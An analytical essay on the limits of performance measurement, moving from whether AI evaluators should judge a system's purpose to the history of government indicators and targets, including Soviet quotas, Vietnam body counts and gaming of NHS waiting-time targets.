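Evaluators might accept all this and still reply that judging purposes is not their job, because they know how to run tests and nobody elected them to decide what society should want.

The National Audit Office audits British government spending. *Part II Economy, Efficiency and Effectiveness Examinations* of the National Audit Act 1983 lets the head of the office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a public body has used its resources. It does not entitle the Comptroller "to question the merits of the policy objectives" of that body.

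The National Audit Office calls its criteria the "three Es". Economy means minimising the cost of resources. Efficiency is the relationship between what a service produces and the resources it uses. Effectiveness is the relationship between intended and actual results. If a government introduces identity cards to reduce benefit fraud, an auditor can report that the cards cost twice the budget, that each office issues too few of them, and that fraud barely fell, but not that citizens should not have to carry cards, because even effectiveness, the broadest of the three criteria, is measured against the intended result.

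The limit exists because ministers are accountable for policy objectives. They choose the objectives and answer for them to Parliament, where members debate them and select committees examine them, and voters can then remove the government. The Comptroller does not answer to voters. The National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2016-17 Highlights* (2017) explains that the office is independent of government, that its head is an officer of the House of Commons, and that its work supports Parliament in holding the government to account. If the Comptroller could declare a policy misguided, an unelected official would be competing with elected ones, and the governing party would have a reason to dismiss the office's figures as political opposition.

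The limit is less clear in practice, because a finding that identity cards did nothing to reduce fraud will damage the policy even if the auditor never mentions its merits. Auditors also influence politics by choosing what to examine. According to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General’s powers* (2016), the Comptroller decides whether, when and how many value-for-money examinations to carry out. An evaluator who declines to judge an AI system's purpose has the same kind of influence by choosing which tests to run.

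The objection about mandates is therefore sound as a point about evaluators, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is only that a suite's scores don't account for the other considerations. That leaves open who should weigh them.

British auditors can leave aside the merits of a policy because others have already judged them: ministers have defended the policy and Parliament has voted the money. An AI developer often chooses a system's purpose, selects the tests and decides on the release, without any outside body having approved the purpose. If evaluators also leave the merits aside, they may leave the decision about whether the system should exist to the company that profits from it. Evaluators could at least state in their reports which considerations they didn't assess, which doesn't require them to judge whether the system should exist.

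### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues argue against a whole class of systems, which they call *predictive optimization*, mostly on the grounds that the systems don't do what their developers promise. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college uses predictive optimization if it trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it applies an ordinary rule such as admitting everyone above a certain test score.

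Wang and colleagues compiled 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. One was COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Others predict child maltreatment, success in a job or repayment of a loan. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections and report at least partial evidence for each one in all eight cases.

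Some of these objections concern errors. People's lives are hard to predict, a model may perform worse for some groups, and it may be used in a place unlike those its data came from. For example, courts have used one pretrial risk tool in areas where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its risk thresholds led them to detain too many people.

The other four would largely survive perfect prediction of the chosen target:

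- **A good prediction can lead to a bad decision.** If a judge sets higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
- **The target may be a poor proxy.** ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients who need extra care, predicts their healthcare costs. Patients with poor access to care may cost little however ill they are.
- **People can't effectively contest the result.** A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and they had no recourse.
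- **People change their behaviour to suit the system.** A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people with kidney disease less reason to look after them.

In the Dutch case, perfect prediction would have prevented the false accusations. But accurate prediction doesn't help a person who wants to challenge the rule itself.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imaginary American state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. The state expects accidents among teenagers to fall by 15% while the number of teenage drivers rises by 10%. But wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances. Teenagers who pass consider themselves safe drivers and take more risks. Those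 who fail face bullying and can't find out why the state refused them. Most readers will dislike this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think existing systems seem more acceptable only because people have grown used to them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why a particular one is not harmful. Until now, critics have had to show that a system does harm. This argument has an advantage over a general appeal to values because it holds developers to their own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. However, much of it might not apply to a system that met those claims. Wang and colleagues reply that the flaws are inherent in the approach. That is plausible for the four flaws listed above, but it is harder to establish from eight cases that every future system will have them.

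Wang and colleagues' presumption against the algorithm also needs to be compared with the alternatives. If a court gives up its algorithm, a judge will decide instead, and they accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. They point out that simple formulas that a person can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. That is a good reply where such a formula exists, but otherwise a presumption against the algorithm favours the judge, who ought to face the same questions.

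Evidence about performance can sometimes settle whether a system should exist, mostly by showing that it should not. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes using questions about validity when deciding whether to build an algorithm at all. If the only reason to use a bail algorithm is that it predicts reoffending, and it can't, there is no reason to use it. But even if the algorithm predicts reoffending well, a court still has to decide whether it should detain people for what they might do.

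### Bans that depend on purpose and consent

Legislators can decide whether a system should exist without first measuring how well it works. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices in the Union. The original eight include certain kinds of social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. None of these three bans exempts sufficiently accurate systems. The ban on crime prediction covers a small part of what Wang and colleagues oppose.

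The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Because the second ban depends on consent, two identical images can have a different legal status, and no test of image quality could tell them apart. Better performance can also count against a system, since the ban covers realistic depictions but not cartoonish ones.

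If a developer intends a system to produce such material, selling the system is illegal however well its other features work. General image generators are harder to judge, because almost any capable one could produce these images if its developer did nothing to stop it. For them, the ban applies only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer will need test results to show this, but legislators set no figure for "sufficiently".

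The bans also leave open whether the capability may exist. Legislators state in the same preamble that developers may keep working on the technical ability to generate images. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital-rights groups, complains that companies can still export systems they may not sell inside the EU.

A decision made without scores can also be hasty. The ban on intimate images was not in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and Cuatrecasas traces it to positions that the Council and the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. Member states disagreed about whether to add bans at that stage. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Finland warned that new prohibitions could delay the legislation and make it less predictable. EDRi accepts that the harms are real but considers the bans rushed, and argues that legislators should have used the AI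 Act's existing review procedure for changing the list.

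## How governments came to measure efficiency, 1900 to 1980

American reformers were working out how to measure public services decades before Parliament told British auditors not to question policy objectives. A *performance indicator* is a published or managed number that represents how well a public body does its work. The reformers first wanted such numbers to catch dishonest officials, which didn't require them to agree on what a good city would look like.

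### Counting bathers in New York

Tammany Hall, a Democratic party organisation that rewarded its friends with jobs and contracts, dominated New York City's politics in the early 1900s. Reformers set up a Bureau of City Betterment in 1906 and renamed it the Bureau of Municipal Research a year later. Williams, in *The Bureau of Municipal Besmirch*, describes how officials refused to show the bureau's first secretary, Henry Bruère, the records of the public baths. Manhattan's borough president, John Ahearn, then refused him the records of public works. The reformers instead photographed badly repaired streets and had two watchers spend a week counting the people who entered a bathhouse on West 41st Street. The official attendance figure was almost three times their count.

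The Bureau's pamphlet, *How Manhattan is governed* (1906), also showed that Ahearn's offices had spent more than a million dollars in two years without public contracts. The state governor removed Ahearn in December 1907, the city's aldermen promptly re-elected him, and the courts removed him for good in 1909. The Bureau of Municipal Research (1907) also examined the city's auditors and criticised their audits as futile and their field work as unsupervised.

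Counting worked well against graft because people who disagreed about whether the city should run baths could still agree that it shouldn't report bathers who didn't exist. The reformers also considered what the baths were for. In its chapter on the subject, *How Manhattan is governed* asks what could justify spending nearly $3 million on the baths, and rejects the answer that they make some residents physically comfortable. But the remedies it proposes are competent supervision and accurate bookkeeping, which would help the baths whatever their purpose.

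Reformers soon wanted to measure more than honesty. According to *Measuring Government in the Early Twentieth Century* (Williams, 2003), by 1912 they were measuring inputs, outputs and results, and trying to make reports from different communities comparable. Many admired *scientific management*, a method developed by the engineer Frederick Taylor. He timed factory workers with a stopwatch, redesigned their movements and paid more to those who kept up. Taylor claimed to have increased the amount of pig iron a labourer loaded in a day from 12.5 tons to 47.5, though historians have since found that he embellished the story.

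Residents of a city want different things from it, whereas a steel company knows what it wants from its loaders. Lee's *Bureaus of Efficiency*, a history of the offices that applied these ideas to local government, uses a list of four meanings that "efficiency" had: output compared with input, price compared with cost, personal hard work and thrift, and "social efficiency", which meant reducing disparities, injustice and immorality. A reformer who cared most about social efficiency could still spend the day comparing output with input.

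Voters sometimes noticed the difference. New York's reform mayor John Purroy Mitchel, who had earlier investigated Ahearn, tried to use school buildings more fully by rotating pupils between classrooms, workshops and playgrounds. Many immigrant parents suspected that the aim was to train their children for factory work. Mitchel lost the 1917 election heavily, though the war and a quarrel with Catholic charities also hurt him.

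### Ridley and Simon's four measures

In 1935 Herbert Simon, a student who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked Milwaukee officials how the city should spend extra money on parks. *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008) recounts that school board members wanted to pay for play supervision because they valued recreation most, while public works officials wanted to pay for maintenance because they valued green space most. Simon concluded that they couldn't make a rational decision while they weighted the goals differently.

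Simon then went to work for Clarence Ridley, the director of the International City Managers' Association. Cities were already comparing themselves by numbers. The United States Chamber of Commerce, for example, had started contests in fire protection, public health and traffic safety in 1923. But a city could look good because it spent a lot, worked hard or was lucky. Ridley and Simon (1938) therefore separated cost, effort, performance and result in *Measuring municipal activities*.

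An invented fire department shows the difference:

| Measure | What it records | One year's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Money spent | $2 million |
| Effort | Staff time and equipment | 60,000 hours, 5 engines |
| Performance | Work done | 300 fires put out, 4,000 buildings inspected |
| Result | Effect on the city | $1 million of property and two lives lost |

Suppose the department inspects more buildings and prevents 100 fires. It now puts out 200 fires instead of 300 at the same total cost, so its cost per fire rises from about $6,700 to $10,000. A council that looked only at cost per fire would think the department had become less efficient, although fewer buildings had burned.

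The result is closer to what residents care about, but the fire department only partly controls it. An undated civic guide from the Tax Foundation lists other influences, including water supply, building laws, the police and the climate. American fire insurers graded towns on such defences, and towns with good grades paid lower base insurance rates. Ridley and Simon thought it impossible to calculate how much of the difference between two cities' results came from their officials rather than from local conditions.

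They also doubted that results could be added up. As Rothstein reports, they asked whether a library should get credit for the quality of the books it lends, and whether a death rate should count the lives of children, workers and the elderly equally. They thought a better reading score mattered only for what the pupil later did with the skill. Even with perfect measurements of each goal, no one could give a service an overall grade without first deciding how much weight each goal should have.

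Rothstein seems to go too far in reading the book as concluding that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate for public services. Its subtitle refers to "suggested criteria and reporting forms for appraising administration", and a year earlier Ridley and Simon had described such measures as practical tools for choosing between courses of action. They knew that efficiency was not the same as purpose, but still thought a council would choose better with figures. Tuttle, a former city manager, writes that hardly anyone built on their work in the following decades, perhaps because academics found it too practical and practitioners found it too academic.

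### Ridgway's cases and the Soviet quota

Ridley and Simon wrote mainly about what a council could learn from measurement. The management scholar V. F. Ridgway was more interested in how measurement changed employees' work. Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, summarises Ridgway's 1956 article of the same name, which examines single, multiple and composite measures.

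The simplest cases involve a single measure. A public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed and found jobs for very few applicants. A law enforcement agency gave its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, and toward the end of the month they picked easy cases and delayed more urgent ones. Factory managers who wanted to set monthly production records neglected repairs.

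An employer can respond by measuring several things. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended eight, from profitability to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that each manager must then judge whether an improvement on one measure is worth a loss on another.

A composite measure avoids this by combining all the items into one score, each with a fixed weight, so a manager who neglects one item loses points. Ridgway mentioned no trouble with a composite that outsiders used to rank companies' managements. But one that the Air Force used on its own crews caused tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

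Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* also reports the article's point that employees are likely to treat even figures collected purely for information as defining what matters in their job. It also notes that Ridgway reportedly drew on studies of Soviet planning, where quotas had much more serious consequences.

A *target* is a level of an indicator that an organization must reach, usually with a reward or penalty attached. Soviet planners set output targets for factories, often in tons, metres or pieces. In 1930 the Putilov works in Leningrad had a target of 12,000 tractors in one year. After it missed its quota for months, the police arrested its technical director and several engineers for "wrecking". Managers under such pressure often rushed production at the end of the month, a practice known as storming, then spent the start of the next recovering.

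The unit of measurement also affected the product. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured them in tons. Counting them instead would have favoured small ones. Managers also had targets for cost, quality and variety, but output usually came first because their bonuses depended on it. The economist David Granick compared the use of single and multiple criteria of success in the conclusion of *Management of the Industrial Firm in the USSR*.

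Khrushchev's complaint shows that Soviet leaders knew that measuring chandelier production by weight didn't give people what they needed, but they had no easy alternative. In a market, customers would have refused to buy the heavy chandeliers, but planners had to give thousands of factories instructions that an inspector could check. A reform in 1965 replaced gross output with sales and profit as the main targets. The state still set most prices, so a high profit didn't necessarily mean that a factory was making what people wanted.

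### Programme budgeting at the Pentagon

When Robert McNamara became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, the Army, Navy and Air Force each prepared a budget divided into items such as pay, equipment and construction. The budgets showed planners what the services bought, but not what the purchases were for or whether two services were buying weapons for the same task.

McNamara brought in economists from RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and they introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. It had five main elements, which are easiest to follow for nuclear weapons:

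1. **Objectives.** Officials state what they want to achieve, such as deterring a Soviet attack by being able to retaliate after one.
2. **Programmes.** They group everything that serves the objective, so Air Force bombers and Navy submarines appear together.
3. **Alternatives.** They compare different ways to reach the objective, for instance more submarines or more bombers.
4. **Costs.** They estimate the full cost over several years, including crews and maintenance.
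5. **Outputs.** They estimate what each alternative would achieve, such as how many weapons would survive a first strike and what damage these could do.

Officials then recorded their choices in a five-year plan, from which they drew up the annual budget.

PPBS was good at showing when more weapons would add little. For example, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two of McNamara's analysts, estimated in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill 30% of its population and destroy 76% of its industry. Doubling the number would raise these figures to only 39% and 77%. Generals who asked for more missiles now had to explain what the extra ones were for.

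The calculation couldn't show whether a government should threaten to kill tens of millions of people, or how many deaths were enough to deter an attack. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the required level of destruction was a judgement. Comparisons between weapons could also leave out political effects. In November 1962, McNamara persuaded President Kennedy to cancel Skybolt, an air-launched missile that had failed its tests. Britain had given up its own missiles because it expected to buy Skybolt, so the cancellation caused a diplomatic crisis that ended only when Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles instead.

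### Why civilian agencies dropped the system

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered most large civilian agencies to adopt the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). Some produced useful work. In 1966 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare estimated that a seat belt campaign would cost $87 for each death it prevented, compared with $3,470 for a cervical cancer programme. This was a strong argument for seat belts, but if officials counted only deaths, a programme that relieved arthritis would look almost worthless because arthritis kills few people.

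The system never took hold in most agencies. They had few trained analysts and had to produce large quantities of documents on a fixed schedule. Allen Schick, a political scientist, found in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the analysts had worked largely apart from the people who prepared the budgets. Congress also kept voting money to agencies under the old headings. In June 1971, under President Nixon, the budget office told agencies they no longer had to submit the main PPBS documents, though the Pentagon kept its version. According to a history from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, other federal agencies did not begin measuring performance in earnest until a 1993 law required it.

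The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the difficulty was political as well as administrative. In *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966), he accepted that analysts can look for the cheapest way to reach a given objective. But officials who draw up programmes also have to make political choices about which objectives count and which activities belong together. A school lunch, for example, can belong to a programme for education, health, farm support or poverty relief, and how worthwhile it looks depends on which one officials choose.

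In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky added that nobody knew how to do this for a whole government at once. He attributed the Pentagon's success to years of earlier research and a small group of talented analysts, which other departments couldn't acquire just by being told to. He wanted analysts to study a few important questions well. *Performance Measurement in Practice: A Methodology Gone Amuck!* similarly complains that early users of programme budgeting and related methods revised their measures as they learned, but later users turned the work into fixed steps.

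Wildavsky's criticism is more convincing against requiring the analysis everywhere than against the analysis itself, since the seat-belt study was useful even though it couldn't rank every health programme. Not all of the system's supporters confused efficiency with purpose, either. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, described analysts as advocates for efficiency in a continuing political argument.

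### Counting bodies and grading hamlets

American commanders in Vietnam, the war behind the McNamara fallacy, relied heavily on counting. Armies usually measure progress by the territory they take, but this war had no stable front line. The American commander, General William Westmoreland, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, could replace them. The *body count*, the number of enemy dead that units reported, was therefore a direct measure of his strategy's progress.

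The body count was unreliable because units often couldn't tell fighters from civilians, and officers who reported more dead had better prospects of promotion. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who answered, 61% said that units often inflated the count, and 2% considered it a valid measure of progress. In one operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, an American division reported almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

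Even an accurate count would not have shown whether South Vietnamese villagers supported their government. In 1967, American officials introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to track the struggle over the countryside. Each month, American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine of the indicators covered security, such as enemy military activity, and the rest covered development, such as schools and medical care.

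The overall grade was an average, so it had the weighting problem that Ridley and Simon had described. A hamlet with an A for every development indicator and a C for every security indicator got a B overall, though a villager afraid of being shot might not think a good school made up for the danger. An adviser had about 50 hamlets to grade, often spoke no Vietnamese, and depended on local officials for information. In 1970 analysts replaced the advisers' grades with answers to factual questions, and a computer calculated the results. This made grading more consistent but did not measure what villagers thought. Analysts tried to learn that from separate opinion surveys, but people in a war zone had good reason to be careful about what they told an interviewer.

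Officials in Washington and Saigon used the grades to follow the war and to defend it in public. In late 1967 they announced that 67% of South Vietnamese lived in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later the communists attacked cities across the country in the Tet Offensive, and the figure fell to about 60%. It exceeded 90% in the early 1970s. South Vietnam lost the war in 1975 to the regular North Vietnamese army, which doesn't prove that the later grades were wrong, because the system had never measured whether the South could resist an invasion.

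Historians disagree about how much such numbers influenced decisions. In the familiar account, McNamara and the generals believed they were winning because they trusted their figures. Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the Army collected many indicators besides the body count but had no clear idea which of them showed progress. Enthoven and Smith say that McNamara's analysts had little influence on how the military fought and that the war suffered from too little analysis. Their position gave them a reason to say so, but some records support them. In 1967 the analysts used combat reports to show that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its own losses, which meant that Westmoreland's strategy was unlikely to work. By then McNamara himself doubted that more troops would win the war.

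The evidence that the body count affected how some units fought is therefore stronger than the evidence that it deceived McNamara. Some officials also raised objections that the figures didn't address. When McNamara supported spraying rice fields with herbicide in 1962 to starve the Viet Cong, the diplomat Averell Harriman objected that it would harm innocent people. The spraying went ahead, and in April 1963 McNamara received a report praising it for destroying enough rice to feed 1,000 Viet Cong for a year, but that figure didn't show who would otherwise have eaten the rice.

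### Productivity in the 1970s

American cities returned to measurement in the 1970s, when Japanese manufacturers were outdoing American ones and "productivity" became a popular cause. Harry Hatry and others at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, developed measures of efficiency and effectiveness for public services. Tuttle recalls that cities were slow to use them. As an intern in Pensacola, Florida, he divided output by input for five city operations and found productivity falling at the airport and rising in the water service. Once he had a paid job, he mostly put measurement aside as an academic exercise.

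Cost also affected what governments measured. In early trials in 1970, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey of what pupils know, sent trained evaluators to watch 13- and 17-year-olds draw up recommendations together. The evaluators rated whether the pupils could apply democratic procedures. Rothstein reports that the survey dropped such exercises as too expensive when its budget shrank.

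## What targets achieved and distorted in public services after 1980

Tuttle could put his productivity figures aside in Pensacola because nothing depended on them. From the 1980s, governments made money, jobs and reputations depend on such figures. The British political scientist Christopher Hood named the wider movement *New Public Management*. Its supporters wanted public bodies to run more like businesses, giving managers more freedom in how they worked and holding them accountable for measurable results.

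Targets also appealed to many public managers. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that managers without clear targets often have to pursue conflicting, half-stated objectives, and so fail whatever they do. In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required federal agencies to write strategic plans, set measurable annual goals and report on their progress, though it attached few penalties to failure. Britain went further. The Treasury tied targets to departments' budgets from 1998, and from 2001 a unit working for Prime Minister Tony Blair tracked the most important ones.

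### How a reward can reduce unrewarded work

Ridgway had collected cases in which employees neglected whatever their employer didn't count. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of when to expect this.

A worker spends $t_1$ hours on a task the employer measures and $t_2$ hours on one it doesn't. The employer pays a bonus $b$ for each measured hour. The work also has a personal cost to the worker, $C(t_1, t_2)$, which covers tiredness, boredom and the loss of time for other things. The worker chooses the hours that make $b\,t_1 - C(t_1, t_2)$ as large as possible. Nobody pays for the unmeasured task, so the worker continues with it only until another hour would start to feel like a burden, which is the point where its marginal cost $C_2$ is zero. If the bonus rises and $t_1$ changes, $t_2$ must change too, to keep $C_2$ at zero:

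$$C_{12}\,dt_1 + C_{22}\,dt_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$C_{22}$ is positive because each extra hour on a task is harder than the one before. The result therefore depends on $C_{12}$, which is how much harder an extra hour on the measured task makes an hour on the unmeasured one. If $C_{12}$ is positive, a bigger bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

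Suppose a hospital counts the hours a doctor spends on new patients but not the hours spent on follow-up appointments. With no bonus, the doctor willingly spends four hours a day on each. Let $x$ and $y$ be the hours above four on new patients and follow-ups, and let the burden on the doctor be $C = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}xy$, which makes $C_{12}$ 0.5 and $C_{22}$ 1. Each extra hour on new patients then displaces half an hour of follow-ups.

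| Bonus | Hours on new patients | Hours on follow-ups | Value to patients if both kinds of hour are worth 1 | Value if a follow-up hour is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

The hospital's figures double however much follow-ups matter. Patients gain overall if follow-ups matter as much as the other kind of appointment, break even if they matter twice as much, and lose if they matter three times as much.

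If $C_{12}$ were zero, perhaps because the hospital had hired someone else to handle the new patients' paperwork, the doctor would still do four hours of follow-ups. If it were negative, because practice at one task made the other easier, follow-ups would increase. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. The model doesn't determine how large $C_{12}$ is in a real hospital, so it has to be estimated from data.

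### Waiting times in England and Scotland

English hospitals provided such data in the early 2000s. For decades, National Health Service (NHS) patients had waited a long time for planned operations, and voters cared about the delays. From 2001 to July 2005, officials gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The stars summarised about 50 kinds of targets, and a few key ones counted most. Managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs, while successful trusts got more autonomy. Critics called the system "targets and terror".

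Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40%, but by early 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted the English system.

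Hospitals had supplied many of these figures themselves and had a reason to make them look better than they were. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, therefore used individual patients' records to calculate the time between a doctor's decision to admit a patient and the admission. They compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999. This comparison should exclude the effects of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique.

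Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which is longer than nine in ten waits, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. The team's *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) also shows a fall in the proportion of people waiting over six, nine and twelve months, though the size of the fall depends on the data source.

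Hospitals might have achieved this by doing less of something else, as the multitask model predicts. Propper and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, but emergency admissions and the length of planned patients' stays did not change significantly. The proportion of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, against an average of 1.7%. Among heart-attack patients it fell by 2.1 points, against an average of 15.8%. More routine operations would lower the overall death rate, since few patients die after them, but wouldn't explain the fall among heart-attack patients.

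Targets probably didn't save those heart-attack patients either. When Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another, the ones under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates. They did admit more patients, just under 1% more for each extra percentage point of their waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit. This increase in admissions makes it less likely that an unrelated change after 1999 caused the English improvement.

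These results are good evidence that the targets shortened waits. The evidence that they did so without making care worse is weaker, because death rates are a crude measure of care. They rarely reflect harms such as a longer wait for a check-up or a lack of help with eating.

Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets may have worked partly because most people agreed that the waits were too long, which gave staff a shared goal. Managers also knew years in advance that the limits would tighten. The maximum wait for a planned operation fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation. The government was also spending more on health. Propper and colleagues still find a fall in waits after allowing for spending, but more money and staff would make it easier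 to do the measured work without taking time from other work.

### False figures and neglected patients

A hospital can improve its figures by treating people faster, changing how it records them, or moving staff away from patients no target covers. English trusts did all three, though ministers wanted only the first.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. At some trusts, a graph showed a tall spike at exactly eight minutes, followed by a gap where slightly longer times should have been. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category, and others put more than 50%.

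Some emergency departments kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target, which may have delayed help for others who needed those ambulances. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so some put the trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring. Patients were seen faster in those weeks, but the improvement may have ended when the measuring did.

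In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in emergency departments. In a survey, only 77% of patients recalled a stay that short. People may misremember how long they were there, but the gap is large.

Hospitals had some discretion over their waiting lists for operations. They could suspend a patient who wasn't ready for surgery, or remove one who no longer needed it, and neither counted toward the target. Propper and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of target pressure led to about 2% more suspensions and 2.7% more removals. They think this was either better management of the lists or manipulation too small to affect overall outcomes. They concede, though, that removed patients may have received no hospital treatment, in which case a study of treated patients would miss them. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting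 errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

The worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe involved accurate figures. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. The hospital made the same choice as the invented doctor, and its figures clearly did not reflect how much follow-ups mattered. A trust could also earn three stars while running a terrible clinical service, because the ratings covered so little of clinical quality. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

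Nobody knows how common gaming was, because the government had no systematic check on the data behind the ratings and evidence of gaming mostly turned up by accident. Bevan and Hood estimate from scattered studies that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the figures, depending on the target. They conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic but that nobody could tell how much of them was real. Propper and colleagues' later comparison with Scotland answered much of that question for planned operations, but it didn't cover the targets for ambulances and emergency departments.

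### What went wrong at Mid Staffordshire

The best-known case of neglect is Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there left patients in soiled bedding and put food and water out of their reach. Receptionists with no medical training made the first assessment of people arriving in the emergency department. The trust had cut staff to save money while it applied for foundation status, which gave trusts more independence. It got that status in 2008.

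Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries. In 2010 he reported that managers had given high priority to the targets, especially the four-hour limit, and that staff feared losing their jobs if they missed them. In 2013 he attributed the failure partly to a focus on access targets, balancing the budget and gaining foundation status at the expense of acceptable care. He also criticised the trust's board for not listening to patients, and regulators for relying on each other to notice problems. His recommendations included enforceable minimum standards of care and a legal duty to tell patients when treatment had harmed them.

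The inquiries heard from many witnesses and are convincing about what happened in Stafford, but they are less useful for judging targets in general. The hospital was short of nurses and money as well as under pressure from targets, and an inquiry into one failed hospital has no successful hospital to compare it with. Other trusts faced the same targets without collapsing. Stafford also doesn't contradict the research on waiting times, because most of the failures came after the period in which Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, and one bad hospital would hardly affect a national average.

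### Why the job-training indicators missed the benefits

Anyone walking through the wards in Stafford could have seen the neglect, but the staff of an American job-training programme could not have seen what was wrong with it by looking. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, which Congress passed in 1982, more than 600 local centres trained poor and unemployed people. Officials judged the centres by whether trainees had jobs and how much they earned, both when they left the programme and 13 weeks later.

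But training is meant to make people better off than they would have been without it. Suppose one trainee earns $400 a week after a course and would have earned $390 without it, while another earns $250 and would have earned $100. The first trainee looks better on the indicator, although the course raised the second trainee's earnings by 15 times as much. The centre's records contain only the $400 and the $250, because nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the course.

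An experiment can estimate the difference for groups of people. At 16 centres, researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could enter the programme and a control group barred from it for 18 months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job. They estimated how much the programme had increased each subgroup's earnings and employment, then checked whether the subgroups with the biggest gains also did best on the official indicators.

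No indicator explained more than 13% of the variation in the benefit from training. Among women, each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with about $578 less benefit over 18 months. Heckman and colleagues compared four indicators with four measures of benefit, separately for men and women, and 20 of the 32 relationships were negative.

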